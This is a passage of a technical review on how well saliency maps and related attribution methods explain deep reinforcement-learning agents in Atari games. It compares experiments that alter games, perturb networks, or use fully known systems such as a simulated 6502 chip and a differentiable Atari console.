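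Atrey and colleagues recommend treating saliency maps as an exploratory tool for suggesting hypotheses that someone then tests. The results justify this advice but do not show how often conclusions from maps are wrong, because the researchers chose the three hypotheses for being atypical, interesting or popular. *A Differentiable Atari VCS* (2026) overstates the evidence when it summarises the study as showing that popular saliency-based explanations of Atari agents do not hold up.

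### The objection about manual inspection

Huber and colleagues criticise this approach because people have to inspect the maps both to form the hypotheses and to check them. That takes a lot of work, and when a hypothesis fails, the experimenter cannot tell whether the map was faulty or the viewer misread it.

The complaint about checking is fair for Breakout, where the evidence is pictures, but less so for Amidar, where software measured the saliency inside boxes and calculated the correlations. A person still had to choose the hypothesis, boxes and manipulations, but the same code could then run on thousands of screens.

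The more serious problem is working out what a negative result means, and automation alone would not solve it. In the enemy test, the lack of a trend could mean that the map is wrong, that the agent ignores distance, or that distance through the maze would have been a better measure. Huber and colleagues' alternative, the insertion test, does not need a human viewer, but it does not show whether an agent has learned to aim or to avoid enemies. Behavioural tests like those by Foley's and Tosch's groups can help to separate the explanations, as long as experimenters run them on the same agent whose maps they are testing.

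### Other agents and other maps

Nobody appears to have repeated these saliency tests on a DQN, or with Grad-CAM or Integrated Gradients. The closest extension is *Measuring Interventional Robustness in Reinforcement Learning* (2022), which comes from the same laboratory but uses no saliency maps. Avery, Kenney and colleagues trained agents with eight algorithms, including DQN, on all three ToyBox games. For each algorithm, they compared ten agents that differed only in their random seed. They took 30 states from games played by an eleventh agent, applied dozens of changes to each state, such as removing a shield in Space Invaders, and measured how similarly the ten agents acted.

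Agents with good scores often acted differently from one another. In Space Invaders, Avery and colleagues classify DQNs trained for 10 million frames as competent but diverse. A saliency map that correctly shows what causes one DQN's actions may therefore be wrong about another with the same design and a similar score. A replication of the saliency tests would need several agents per algorithm to show whether the results are due to the method or to how one particular agent acts.

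An earlier study, *Measuring and Characterizing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018), also used no saliency maps and tested Amidar agents in states that ordinary play cannot reach. *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Beylier, Selder and colleagues, 2025) includes DQNs and combines maps with tests of behaviour, but it compares saliency totals for whole objects across agents and does not repeat the three tests.

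The tests would need some changes to work on a DQN. For the score display, the map should explain the gap between the Q-values of the two best actions as well as the Q-value of the chosen one.

Integrated Gradients with a black baseline would pass the Breakout test trivially, because the gap's black pixels would score zero wherever the experimenter moved the gap. A more useful baseline would be the same screen with the gap filled with bricks. The scores would then add up to the effect of opening the gap, and the experimenter could compare this effect between the original wall and its mirror image.

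Grad-CAM's maps are coarse, which makes it hard to measure the saliency of a single enemy. Neighbouring cells of a DQN's map are about 15 pixels apart horizontally and 20 vertically on the original screen. Atrey and colleagues measured each enemy's saliency in a box of 7 by 7 pixels. If those are pixels of the original screen, an enemy would share its Grad-CAM values with the surrounding passages and any other characters in them, including the player when the two are close. An enemy could then seem to become more salient as it approached, only because the player is salient. To check for this, the experimenter could move the enemy away and see whether the highlight near the player stays the same.

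## Tests that alter the game and watch the score

When Atrey and colleagues changed the displayed score in Amidar, the agent played worse, but almost any change to a game might do some harm. A fuller test has four steps:

1. Use saliency maps to find the object that an agent seems to depend on most.
2. Alter that object for whole games and measure how far the score falls.
3. Alter objects that the maps barely highlight, changing about as many pixels, and measure the score again.
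4. Compare the losses. If the maps are right, the highlighted object should cost the agent much more.

An experimenter can also change the game in the same way for several agents whose maps differ. If the maps show what causes the agents' actions, the agents whose maps highlight the changed object should lose the most points.

### Recoloured bricks in Breakout

Beylier and colleagues made both comparisons. They trained ten agents with each of four algorithms: DQN, A2C, PPO and QR-DQN. QR-DQN is a variant of DQN that estimates the spread of possible future rewards as well as their average. All the agents had the same network design up to the last hidden layer.

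Beylier and colleagues mainly used layer-wise relevance propagation to measure saliency. They added up the saliency of the pixels in each object, averaged the sums over 50 screens, and compared the objects' shares. They used the same 50 screens for every agent and stage of training, so differences between agents had to come from the networks' weights.

Early in training, saliency changed in similar ways under all four algorithms. The bricks and score display lost saliency, while the ball and paddle gained it, before the agents' scores noticeably improved. Later the algorithms diverged, and the bricks regained a large share of saliency only in the DQN and QR-DQN agents.

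Every million training steps, Beylier and colleagues had each agent play ten games with recoloured bricks. As a control, they recoloured the score display and the wall above the bricks, which changed a similar number of pixels.

| Agents | Bricks' share of saliency | Change in score, bricks recoloured | Change in score, display and wall recoloured |
|---|---|---|---|
| DQN and QR-DQN | About 60% | Approached −100% | None measurable |
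| A2C and PPO | About 20% | About 0% | None measurable |

The maps correctly predicted which agents would fail. Lack of skill does not explain the failures, because the QR-DQN agents normally scored about 400, as much as the A2C and PPO agents. The DQN agents scored about 200.

The algorithms differ in other ways that might make DQNs fragile, so a comparison within one algorithm is more convincing. DQN and QR-DQN agents learn from a replay buffer, a store of past experience that they revisit many times. Beylier and colleagues trained agents with buffers of 100, 1,000, 100,000 and 1,000,000 entries, three agents per size. With larger buffers, the bricks' share of saliency rose from about 25% to about 60%. DQNs with small buffers also coped better with recoloured bricks, although scores in the normal game were similar across buffer sizes. The effect was weaker for QR-DQN.

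Beylier and colleagues repeated the measurements with gradients, SmoothGrad and blur saliency, using five agents per algorithm. In the DQN and QR-DQN agents, all three methods assigned a large share of the saliency to the bricks. In the A2C and PPO agents, which the recolouring did not harm, SmoothGrad also assigned the bricks a larger share than the other methods. The researchers suspect that noise had spread saliency from the ball and the score display into the bricks.

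Relevance propagation started from the network's outputs as a whole, and the other three methods explained the activations of the last hidden layer. None of these maps explained the Q-value of the chosen action, which most saliency maps of a DQN are supposed to explain. The study did not include Grad-CAM or Integrated Gradients.

### A choice between two balls

The second experiment used A2C agents and a custom version of Pong with two balls. The first ball followed the normal rules, so the agent gained a point for getting it past the opponent and lost one for missing it. In one version of the game, the second ball did not affect the score. In another, the agent gained a point for hitting the second ball and lost one for missing it.

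Beylier and colleagues tested 20 trained agents for each version of the game in 100 trials each, set up so that the agent could reach either ball but not both. On average, the agents went more often for the ball with more saliency. This was the first ball if the second was worthless, and the second ball if hitting it earned points. The maps from the other three methods showed the same saliency pattern, though less distinctly.

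The difference in saliency between the balls is unlikely to come from their colours. One was white and the other yellow, but the software turned the screens grey, so their brightness differed by only about 4%. Beylier and colleagues also trained agents with the colours swapped, but this was a weak control because the difference in brightness was so small.

Anyone who knew the rewards could have predicted most of the agents' preferences without a map. But agents trained with a worthless second ball still sometimes went for it, and their maps gave it some saliency. This result is more informative because the rewards alone would not lead a viewer to expect the habit.

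In a third, less direct experiment, PPO agents controlled a simulated arm that had to press one of four buttons. Their maps gave more saliency to the arm's joints and muscles than to vision, which suggested that the agents had memorised where the buttons were. Beylier and colleagues then trained new agents with buttons that moved, and these agents' maps gave the buttons more saliency (p = 0.009 with ten agents per group). A repeat with gradients found a difference in the same direction but was inconclusive. Moving the buttons for the original agents would have tested directly whether they had memorised the positions.

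### What a sum over objects can hide

The Breakout experiment is the best evidence so far that saliency summed over objects reflects what drives an agent's play. It tests many agents, including DQNs, uses a control alteration, and compares agents of the same type whose maps assign different amounts of saliency to the bricks. The main result is broadly the same across four saliency methods.

The comparison between agents also avoids a known bias toward large objects. When Beylier and colleagues doubled the size of the ball in their custom Pong, its share of saliency was much higher even in an untrained network. The wall of bricks is by far the largest object in Breakout, so a share of 60% does not mean that bricks matter more to a DQN than the ball does. But the wall is equally large for every agent, so the difference between 60% and 20% is still meaningful.

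The result does not show that the map of any single screen is correct, because averaging can hide large errors. Suppose the bricks should get 90% of the saliency on half of the screens and 30% on the rest. A method that reversed these percentages would be wrong about every screen, but its average would still be the correct 60%, so it would pass the test.

Summing also hides errors within an object, because a map could highlight the wrong bricks, or the right ones at the wrong moment, without changing the total. This matters for the viewer from the first section, who wanted to know whether a particular gap in the wall explained the agent's next moves.

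The sums used to compare objects also leave out the background, where gradients, SmoothGrad and blur saliency placed over 60% of their saliency in the custom Pong games. Someone looking at a whole map would have to interpret that part as well.

The 50 screens came from games played by trained and untrained A2C agents, so the DQN maps show responses to screens from another agent's games. Beylier and colleagues also tried newly generated screens in Breakout. The shares changed at some stages of training, but the bricks were just as prominent at the end of training.

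### Pong agents that follow the opponent's paddle

Altering the game sometimes reveals a dependence that a viewer would be unlikely to infer from a saliency map. Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues found one in Pong (*Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, 2024).

The researchers had built agents whose decision rules people can read directly. Software lists the objects on the screen, calculates relations between them, such as distance, and passes these numbers to a decision tree that picks the action. In Pong, the tree relied on the vertical distance between the agent's paddle and the opponent's and largely ignored the ball.

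This works because the opponent follows the ball with a small delay. The heights of the ball and the opponent's paddle were 99.6% correlated over 100,000 frames played by a random agent. The ball also flickers on the screen, which makes the paddle a more reliable guide.

Delfosse and colleagues then tested whether ordinary agents that learn from images had the same habit. They made the opponent invisible but left it in the game. Their PPO agents, which averaged 16.4 points in normal Pong, fell to about −20.7, the level of random play. DQN agents suffered similar losses. The saliency maps of both kinds of agent had highlighted the ball and both paddles, so the agents had seemed to be playing sensibly.

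Delfosse and colleagues say this casts serious doubt on the faithfulness of such maps. But the maps correctly highlighted the opponent's paddle, since hiding it ruined the agents' play. The highlight on the ball may also be correct, because if a network ignored the ball completely, its derivatives at the ball's pixels would be zero and covering the ball would change nothing. The agents may well have used both objects, perhaps the opponent for the ball's approximate height and the ball itself for timing. Hiding only the ball would help to test this, but the Pong experiments altered only the opponent.

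The maps' main shortcoming here is that very different strategies could produce the same three highlighted objects. The viewer assumes that the agent watches the ball and monitors the opponent, but nothing in the map suggests that the agent needs to see the opponent to return the ball.

Agents can learn to play Pong without depending on the opponent. When Delfosse and colleagues removed the opponent from the list of objects and retrained their readable agents, the agents averaged 17.5 points in normal Pong and could still play when the opponent was invisible.

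### Simplified games

An invisible opponent makes every screen unfamiliar, so the agents might have failed for that reason alone. A better alteration keeps the opponent visible but breaks its link with the ball. Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues (2025) did this in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* by making the opponent stand still after returning the ball until the agent hits the ball back.

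The alteration is one of more than 200 in HackAtari, a set of tools that changes Atari games by overwriting values in their memory. The study tested agents on 17 games, mostly with changes that should make a game easier or no harder. It also included 128 human players, spread across 15 of the games. Each person practised one game, played it for 15 minutes, and then played an altered version for another 15.

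The table gives scores before and after some of the changes. IMPALA is an actor-critic algorithm, and its agents used a more complex network than the DQNs did.

| Game and change | DQN | PPO | IMPALA | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong, opponent stands still | 19 → −15 | 18 → −15 | 9 → 6 | −15.2 → −12.2 |
| Freeway, all cars stopped | 27 → 0 | 31 → 8 | 33 → 35 | 17.7 → 35.8 |
| Space Invaders, shields moved 3 pixels | 4,173 → 475 | 1,406 → 1,158 | 11,514 → 8,252 | 238 → 287 |
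| Breakout, ball and paddle turned red | 123 → 4 | 391 → 4 | 303 → 76 | 8.4 → 10.3 |
| Breakout, all bricks turned red | 123 → 144 | 391 → 413 | 303 → 247 | Not tested |
| Kangaroo, no monkeys or coconuts | 9,669 → 19 | 13,525 → 0 | 6,244 → 0 | 460 → 2,431 |

To compare games, Delfosse and colleagues calculate how much of an agent's lead over random play is gained or lost:

performance change = (lead in the altered game − lead in the normal game) / |lead in the normal game|

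Random play scores about −20.6 in both versions of Pong, so the DQN's lead over random play fell from 39.6 points to 5.6, a drop of 86%. IMPALA's lead fell by 10%, and people's rose by 55%.

The Pong result greatly strengthens the case that DQN and PPO agents depend on the opponent's paddle, because only the paddle's movement changed, not its appearance. In Space Invaders, the DQN plays far worse when the shields are shifted three pixels to the right. A saliency map can highlight the shields, but it can't show this kind of dependence on their position.

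The Breakout results limit how far the findings about recoloured bricks apply. Turning the bricks red did not harm this study's DQN, but it cut the score of another DQN variant, i-DQN, from 259 to 103. The agents receive grey screens, so a new colour reaches them only as a change in brightness, whose size depends on the colour. The DQNs in the two studies also came from different training runs. The 2025 study made no saliency maps, so we can't tell whether its DQN would have had a lower share of saliency on the bricks.

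Turning the ball and paddle red reduced the DQN and PPO scores to 4. These objects have far fewer pixels than the bricks, so the number of altered pixels is a poor guide to how much the score falls. Beylier and colleagues did not recolour the ball, though doing so would have improved their test.

The Kangaroo result is harder to interpret because removing the monkeys also removes the points for punching them. In the normal game, an agent can earn more points by punching monkeys than by climbing to rescue the baby kangaroo, and trained agents tend to stay on the bottom floor and punch. The near-zero scores without monkeys indicate that the agents had not learned to climb, but they cannot be used to determine which parts of the screen the agents used.

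The comparison with people also has a weakness, because everyone played the altered version last and some of their improvement may come from practice. This matters less for large gains, such as the fivefold increase in Kangaroo, than for small ones.

In *JAXtari*, Delfosse, Emunds and colleagues (2026) extended these tests with rewritten versions of 45 Atari games. They trained PPO agents on 15 of them and tested the agents on altered versions without further training. Performance fell for most combinations of game and alteration, including simplifications and changes of appearance that did not change the rules. This suggests that the earlier failures were not limited to a few handpicked changes, though the experiments did not include DQNs or saliency maps.

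Delfosse and colleagues warn that some alterations are not meaningful tests because they change the goal of the game or the best way to play it. A lower score may then be unavoidable.

### Why a lost game is hard to interpret

Even if the goal stays the same, a drop in score can have several causes. The agent may have needed the information that the alteration removed. It may have played worse because the screen was unfamiliar, which can also happen with occlusion. Or the alteration may have directly caused only a few mistakes, which then led to many others.

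Recoloured bricks illustrate the first two possibilities. Every brick stays in place, so the agent still receives full information about their positions. A DQN may fail because it uses the bricks to plan its shots and no longer recognises them. It may also fail without using the bricks, because its filters respond so strongly to the new brightness that they disturb its estimates for every action.

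The control alteration does not distinguish between these explanations. Recolouring the score display and the wall did not lower performance, so unfamiliar pixels do not lower it everywhere they appear. But the network may be insensitive to those parts of the screen.

This uncertainty matters less for judging a saliency map than for judging the agent. The brick pixels strongly affect the output in both cases, so a map that highlights them is right about their effect. A viewer would be wrong to conclude from the map that the agent has a strategy involving bricks.

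The 2025 study uses simplified games to separate reliance on shortcuts from poor adaptation to harder tasks. Added difficulty cannot explain a lower score in a simplified game, but confusion over an unfamiliar image still could. For example, an agent could follow the ball as a person would and still lose track of it when it turns red, because its filters were not trained to detect a ball of that brightness.

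Because mistakes build up during a game, a small effect on an agent's decisions can look enormous in the score. If an alteration makes an agent pick a fatal action in one of every 100 decisions, its probability of surviving 500 decisions, about half a minute of play, is 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or 0.7%. The score would collapse even though 99% of the decisions were still harmless.

Freeway may be an example of this. The player guides a chicken across a road, and stopped cars should make that easy. But if the chicken stops too, almost nothing on the screen changes. A DQN that receives the same four frames again picks the same action. In this study, it made a random move only about once in 1,000 decisions, so a single wrong choice could keep the chicken in place for most of the game and result in a score of zero.

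An unchanged score is also ambiguous. The A2C and PPO agents that coped with recoloured bricks may ignore the bricks, or they may recognise them in any colour. An agent may also get the same information from another source, or need an object only in rare situations.

Shorter tests can separate some of these causes. An experimenter can alter a feature on screens from ordinary play and count how often the agent's next action changes, before mistakes can build up. They can then keep the feature altered for a few seconds of play, restore it, and see whether the agent recovers. In Pong, for example, they could freeze the opponent for ten steps while the ball approaches and check whether the agent's paddle stops following the ball.

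JAXtari makes such tests much easier because a program can read and edit the position of every object between two steps and redraw the screen. Training is also fast enough to repeat the tests with many agents, since PPO agents finish 100 million steps in under an hour on a single graphics card. An experimenter would have to train new agents, however, because small differences between the original Atari games and the rewritten ones may cause an agent trained on the originals to fail.

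## Tests on systems whose workings are fully known

A collapsed game score is hard to interpret because nobody has an independent account of how the agent's network reaches its decisions. Some researchers therefore test explanation methods on machines that people designed and fully understand. They can then find a method's errors by comparing its explanation with the engineers' knowledge of the machine.

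### Neuroscience on an Atari processor

Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, tested neuroscience methods on the MOS 6502, a processor almost identical to the one in the Atari 2600. An earlier project had photographed the chip under a microscope and worked out how its 3,510 transistors connect, so a program could simulate every one. Jonas and Kording had the simulated chip start up Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, and analysed recordings of its activity as if they came from a brain.

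Jonas and Kording tested cause and effect most directly by jamming one transistor at a time in the "on" position and checking whether each of three games still drew its first frame. Jamming any of 1,560 transistors stopped all three games, any of 1,565 others stopped none, and any of another 186 stopped exactly one. They call it "grossly misleading" to conclude that a transistor in the last group is specific to one game, such as Donkey Kong, because the transistors carry out simple functions, such as adding, that are not specialised for any game.

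The measured effects are still correct, since jamming the transistor stops Donkey Kong but not the other two games. The mistake is to infer a purpose from the effect, and the viewer of a saliency map can make the same mistake even if every number in the map is exact.

The other methods analysed the chip's normal activity without disturbing it, and their results were mixed:

| Method | Finding | What engineers know about the chip |
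|---|---|---|
| Tuning curves | Some transistors switch at rates that depend strongly on the brightness of the latest pixel | The five examples shown have no direct role in setting that brightness |
| Granger causality, which tests whether one region's past activity helps to predict another's | The registers influence the accumulator | Correct |
| Granger causality | In Pitfall, the accumulator does not influence the registers | It does |
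| Non-negative matrix factorisation | Some of six recurring patterns match the clock and the signal for reading and writing memory | Correct, but it explains little about how the chip processes information |

The CoinRun researchers used the same kind of factorisation, but they also tested their features by removing them. Jonas and Kording had no comparable check for their six patterns.

Jonas and Kording set a demanding standard, since they wanted an account of the chip like the one in an engineering textbook, with registers, adders and an instruction decoder. They also recorded only the start-up of each game, with nobody playing. They suggest that jamming transistors would have been more informative if the chip had repeated a single operation, such as one sum. For game-playing agents, the equivalent would be to test screens where the agent has only one decision to make. Jonas and Kording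 did not test any saliency methods, so their results are a reason for caution about interpretation but do not measure how accurate the maps are.

### Knowing the wiring is not enough

Wang and Kording (2022), in *Learning domain-specific causal discovery from time series*, asked more narrowly whether changing one transistor in the same chip affects another within the next half clock cycle. They had the complete wiring diagram, but it does not show the direction of influence along a connection, so to get the right answers they had to disturb the transistors one by one and compare the result with an undisturbed run. In one stretch of 128 half-cycles, only about 300 of some 36,000 transistor pairs were causal.

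With these answers they could score each method instead of judging its output by eye. They trained a neural network to recognise causal pairs from the normal activity of half the chip's transistors, then tested it on the other half. It clearly outperformed Granger causality and other standard methods.

As with the chip, anyone with a DQN's weights can list every operation the network performs, but the list does not directly show how the ball's pixels affect a Q-value. To find out, someone has to change the pixels and run the network.

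Changing one part at a time may not be enough either. *Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network* (Fakhar and Hilgetag, 2022) studied a tiny network that plays Space Invaders. The network was evolved instead of trained with gradients, and its only input is 12 numbers that summarise two frames. It averaged 337 points, against 148 for random play. Fakhar and Hilgetag disabled every neuron and every connection, first one at a time and then in many combinations.

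When Fakhar and Hilgetag disabled the neuron they call "neuron 0", along with all 11 of its connections, the score barely changed. But cutting only the neuron's connection to itself lowered the score more than any other single cut. The network apparently works without the neuron but not with a version of it that lacks its feedback loop. When they estimated Shapley values from 1,000 random orders of removal, neuron 0 ranked as the most important of all.

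They describe the results of single removals as biased. It would be fairer to say that single removals measure only how well the network plays without a given neuron, and it plays about as well without neuron 0. A saliency map based on single occlusions would correctly give that neuron a score near zero, but a viewer would be wrong to conclude that the neuron does nothing.

### An Atari console with gradients

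The simulated processor is also limited as a test for saliency maps because it works in discrete steps and so provides no gradients. Maier, Bayer and Krauss set out to remove this obstacle in *A Differentiable Atari VCS* (VCS is the original name of the Atari 2600). They built two software copies of the whole console, one in the Julia language and one with JAX, a Python library, and both run the original game programs. The JAX version, JAXTARI, is unrelated to JAXtari by Delfosse and colleagues, which rewrites the rules of each game.

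The reference was XITARI, the emulator that DeepMind released with the DQN. On all 64 games tested, both copies matched it in all 128 bytes of memory and every pixel of the screen. For each game, the test compared memory over 30 frames and pixels over 60 frames after the standard start-up. Sixty frames are one second of play, so the test could have missed errors that appear only later in a game.

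A derivative describes the effect of a tiny change, but the values in a console change only in whole steps. For example, the instruction "if this flag is 1, jump 20 places ahead in the program" produces a jump of either 0 or 20. A graph of the jump against the flag is a step, with a slope of zero everywhere except at the edge, where the slope is undefined.

The differentiable console keeps the step when it runs the game and uses a smooth curve only to calculate gradients. The curve for this jump is

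soft jump = 20 × g, with g = 1/(1 + e^(−αz))

Here z is 1 if the flag is set and −1 if it is not, and α controls how steep the curve is. With α = 6 and the flag set, the soft jump is 19.95. The software then passes on

soft jump + (exact jump − soft jump)

and treats the bracket as a constant when it calculates gradients. The sum is exactly 20, so the game runs as it should. But a constant has no slope, so the gradient is that of the soft jump. Maier and colleagues prove that the console therefore behaves identically with and without gradients, whatever the value of α.

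However, the gradient depends on α. The slope of the soft jump with respect to z is about 0.30 with α = 6 and about 4.2 with α = 2, although every pixel of the game is the same. These gradients are substitutes for derivatives that do not exist, and their size depends partly on the programmer's choice of α.

In the console, this problem comes from branches and especially from positions. But the gradient is accurate without smoothing when the graphics chip copies a colour from memory to a pixel, because the pixel's value changes in step with the stored value.

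### The joystick and the cannon

Maier and colleagues illustrate the problem of positions with Space Invaders. Pushing the joystick right moves the player's cannon right, yet the ordinary gradient from the joystick to the screen is zero at every pixel. This is because the joystick affects the screen through the number of the column where the console draws the cannon, and that number changes only in whole steps. A saliency map based on this gradient would be blank.

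To recover the link, they replaced the whole-number position with a smooth one when calculating gradients. Suppose a white cannon on a black background covers columns 40 to 46. Moving it right by a tenth of a pixel lowers the brightness of column 40 from 1 to 0.9 and raises that of column 47 from 0 to 0.1. The columns in between don't change, so the gradient is −1 at column 40, +1 at column 47 and zero between them.

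The map they obtained from the real game has this form. All of its weight lies on the edges of the cannon. They also asked the reverse question, which joystick direction moves the cannon to the right:

| Joystick direction | Ordinary gradient | Gradient with smoothed position |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 0 | +35.7 |
| Left | 0 | −35.7 |
| Up or down | 0 | 0 |

The signs and the zeros for up and down are correct. The size of 35.7 is harder to check because a joystick is either pushed or not, so there is no true derivative to compare it with.

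The demonstration is also easier than a real test would be. Maier and colleagues knew that the link runs through the cannon's position, so they put the smoothing there. A researcher who did not know the route would not know what to smooth. One can also detect the cannon's movement without gradients, by comparing the exact console's screens with and without the joystick pressed.

They acknowledge that they did not rank saliency methods or study a trained agent, and they describe the example as a proof of concept. They offer a machine on which others can run such tests. No follow-up appears to have scored gradients, Grad-CAM, Integrated Gradients and occlusion on a DQN against exact effects. Helmboldt's thesis comes closest among earlier comparisons, but it used a deletion test and did not include Integrated Gradients.

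### What an exact measurement on a DQN would take

Such a study could measure pixel effects without a differentiable console. A DQN is itself differentiable at almost every input, and an experimenter can find the exact effect of any pixel change by running the network again, although there are too many possible changes to test them all.

Replacing each of the 28,224 input numbers in turn with one chosen value takes 28,224 forward passes per state. The table shows how the work grows. Its times assume about 650 passes a second on one graphics card, as in the earlier estimates for DQNs.

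| What the experimenter replaces | Forward passes per state | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Each screen position, in all four frames at once | 7,056 | 11 seconds |
| Each input number | 28,224 | 44 seconds |
| Each input number, with all 255 other shades of grey | 7.2 million | 3 hours |
| Each pair of input numbers | 398 million | 7 days |
| Each group of three | 3.7 trillion | Over 180 years |

Testing one replacement value per pixel is practical, since a study of 1,000 states would take about 12 hours. Testing every shade of grey is practical for a few dozen states, and would settle much of the disagreement over which replacement value to use, because it would measure each pixel's effect for all of them.

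Pairs are needed because single replacements cannot tell a redundant pixel from an irrelevant one. The interaction between two pixels can reveal the difference:

interaction = effect of replacing both − effect of replacing i − effect of replacing j

In the earlier example, where either of two pixels is enough to keep Q at 10, the interaction is 10 − 0 − 0 = 10. For two pixels that do nothing, it is 0. But if any one of three pixels is enough, the effect of each pixel alone and the interaction between any two are again zero. The ball in Breakout covers several pixels in each of four frames, so even a week of computing per state might not reveal all the redundancy among them.

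Working with objects avoids most of this, since a DQN can process every combination of ten objects in under two seconds. The experimenter still has to produce the screens. *OCAtari* (2023), a set of tools that lists the objects in Atari games, also lets an experimenter create new situations by editing the games' memory. For a DQN, the experimenter would have to do this for each of the four input frames.

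The exact copies of the console would help here, because a DQN trained on the original games could be given screens in the same style. An ordinary emulator could also provide these screens, but the JAX copy can run many games at once on a graphics card, at about 3 million steps a second in Pong. It could also compute the gradient of a Q-value with respect to an object's position. Researchers could then move the object by one pixel, redraw the screen and check whether the Q-value changed as the gradient predicted.

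A fair comparison also has to match each map to an effect it could reasonably predict. This means multiplying gradients by the change in brightness and using the replacement as the baseline for Integrated Gradients. For Grad-CAM, the natural reference is the drop in output from setting each of the 49 positions in the last convolutional layer to zero, which takes only 49 partial runs of the network. This tests only positive effects, because the standard map omits the rest. Single-pixel occlusion would get a perfect score by definition, so testing it requires a different reference, such as the effect of redrawing the screen without an object.

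### Matching the score to the intervention

*FlyHack* (Dhawan, 2026) made an exhaustive comparison of this kind on a different sort of network, flyvis, which models the part of a fruit fly's brain that detects motion. Flyvis has about 45,000 neurons of 64 types, wired according to maps of real fly brains. Its roughly 1.5 million connections fall into 604 classes, one for each pair of connected types, and all connections in a class share one adjustable strength. Other researchers trained 50 versions of flyvis to estimate how a scene moves.

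In ten of these models, Dhawan intervened on each of the 604 classes in turn and measured how much the model's response to moving stripes changed. This gives the true effect of every class, though not of every individual connection. The intervention replaced the current that a class carries with one of three things:

- **Nothing:** the current is zero.
- **A typical value:** the average current while the model processes other films.
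- **A contrasting value:** the current from a film that produces the other of the two responses under study.

Dhawan then compared the true effects with two kinds of score. One was Integrated Gradients. The other, edge attribution patching, needs only a single gradient. For a steady current, it amounts to

estimated effect = gradient × (actual current − replacement current)

The choice of replacement value can reverse the ranking. Suppose two classes both have a gradient of 2. The first carries a current of 5, compared with its typical value of 4, and the second carries 3, compared with its typical value of 0. With zero as the replacement, the estimates are 10 and 6, so the first class ranks higher. With the typical values, they are 2 and 6, so the second ranks higher.

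The table compares the scores with the true effects of switching to typical values. A rank correlation of 1 would mean the score put all 604 classes in the right order. The first column of correlations is for ordinary moving stripes, and the second is for stripes that swap light and dark as they move. This swapping reverses the direction the model outputs.

| Method | Replacement assumed by the score | Correlation, ordinary stripes | Correlation, swapping stripes | True top 20 found, on average |
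|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edge attribution patching | Zero | 0.190 | 0.062 | 9.7 |
| Edge attribution patching | Typical value | 0.884 | 0.860 | 13.1 |
| Integrated Gradients | Zero | 0.122 | 0.007 | 8.8 |
| Integrated Gradients | Typical value | 0.565 | 0.385 | 10.1 |

Scores that assume a replacement of zero estimate the effects of setting the current to zero, so they look almost useless as a ranking of all 604 classes when judged against the effects of a different replacement. When Dhawan compared them with the true effects of setting the current to zero, the correlations rose to 0.900 and 0.886 for edge attribution patching and to 0.777 and 0.614 for Integrated Gradients.

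The mismatch did much less harm to the search for the most important classes. Even the worst combination in the table found almost nine of the top 20, while guessing would find fewer than one. A researcher who only wants a short list of candidates can therefore worry less about the mismatch than one who wants to compare effect sizes. The list would still be incomplete, since even the best method missed about seven of the 20.

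Surprisingly, the single gradient did better than Integrated Gradients, which is meant to handle regions where the gradient is misleading. This is probably because Integrated Gradients changed all 604 strengths together, from zero to their trained values, while the true effects come from changing one class at a time. Most points on that path are networks unlike the trained one. Similarly, most points on the path from a black baseline to a game screen are images unlike that screen. The result does not show that gradients would also do better on a DQN, where painting over a bright ball may be a far bigger change than replacing the current in one class. But it is a good reason to include gradients multiplied by the change in brightness in any such test.

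Dhawan also found that a replacement can leak information. Another version of the test used each class's average current during the same film as the replacement. In 16 of 20 searches, a handful of classes seemed enough to reproduce the model's behaviour, but in 13 of those 16, the selected classes contained no route from the light-sensitive cells to the output. The model was getting the direction of motion from the averages. Filling in a missing ball from a DQN's other frames carries the same risk.

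Dhawan ranked the classes by their true individual effects, kept only the top ones and switched off the rest. The typical model needed 320 of the 604 classes to reproduce its original response to at least six of eight films. It also needed 320 when the classes were ranked by Integrated Gradients, although that ranking is far from perfect. An insertion test on a game screen works much like this, so a map that gave each pixel's individual effect exactly could still get a poor insertion score.

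The results also differed between models with the same wiring and training task. Eight of the cell types are known to detect motion in real flies. When their output was silenced, 40 of the 50 models reproduced their normal response to at most two of the eight films, but two models still did so for six. The silenced cells also feed directly into the model's output stage, so some of the damage may have occurred there. As in the ToyBox comparison of DQNs, exact measurements on one model may not hold for another.
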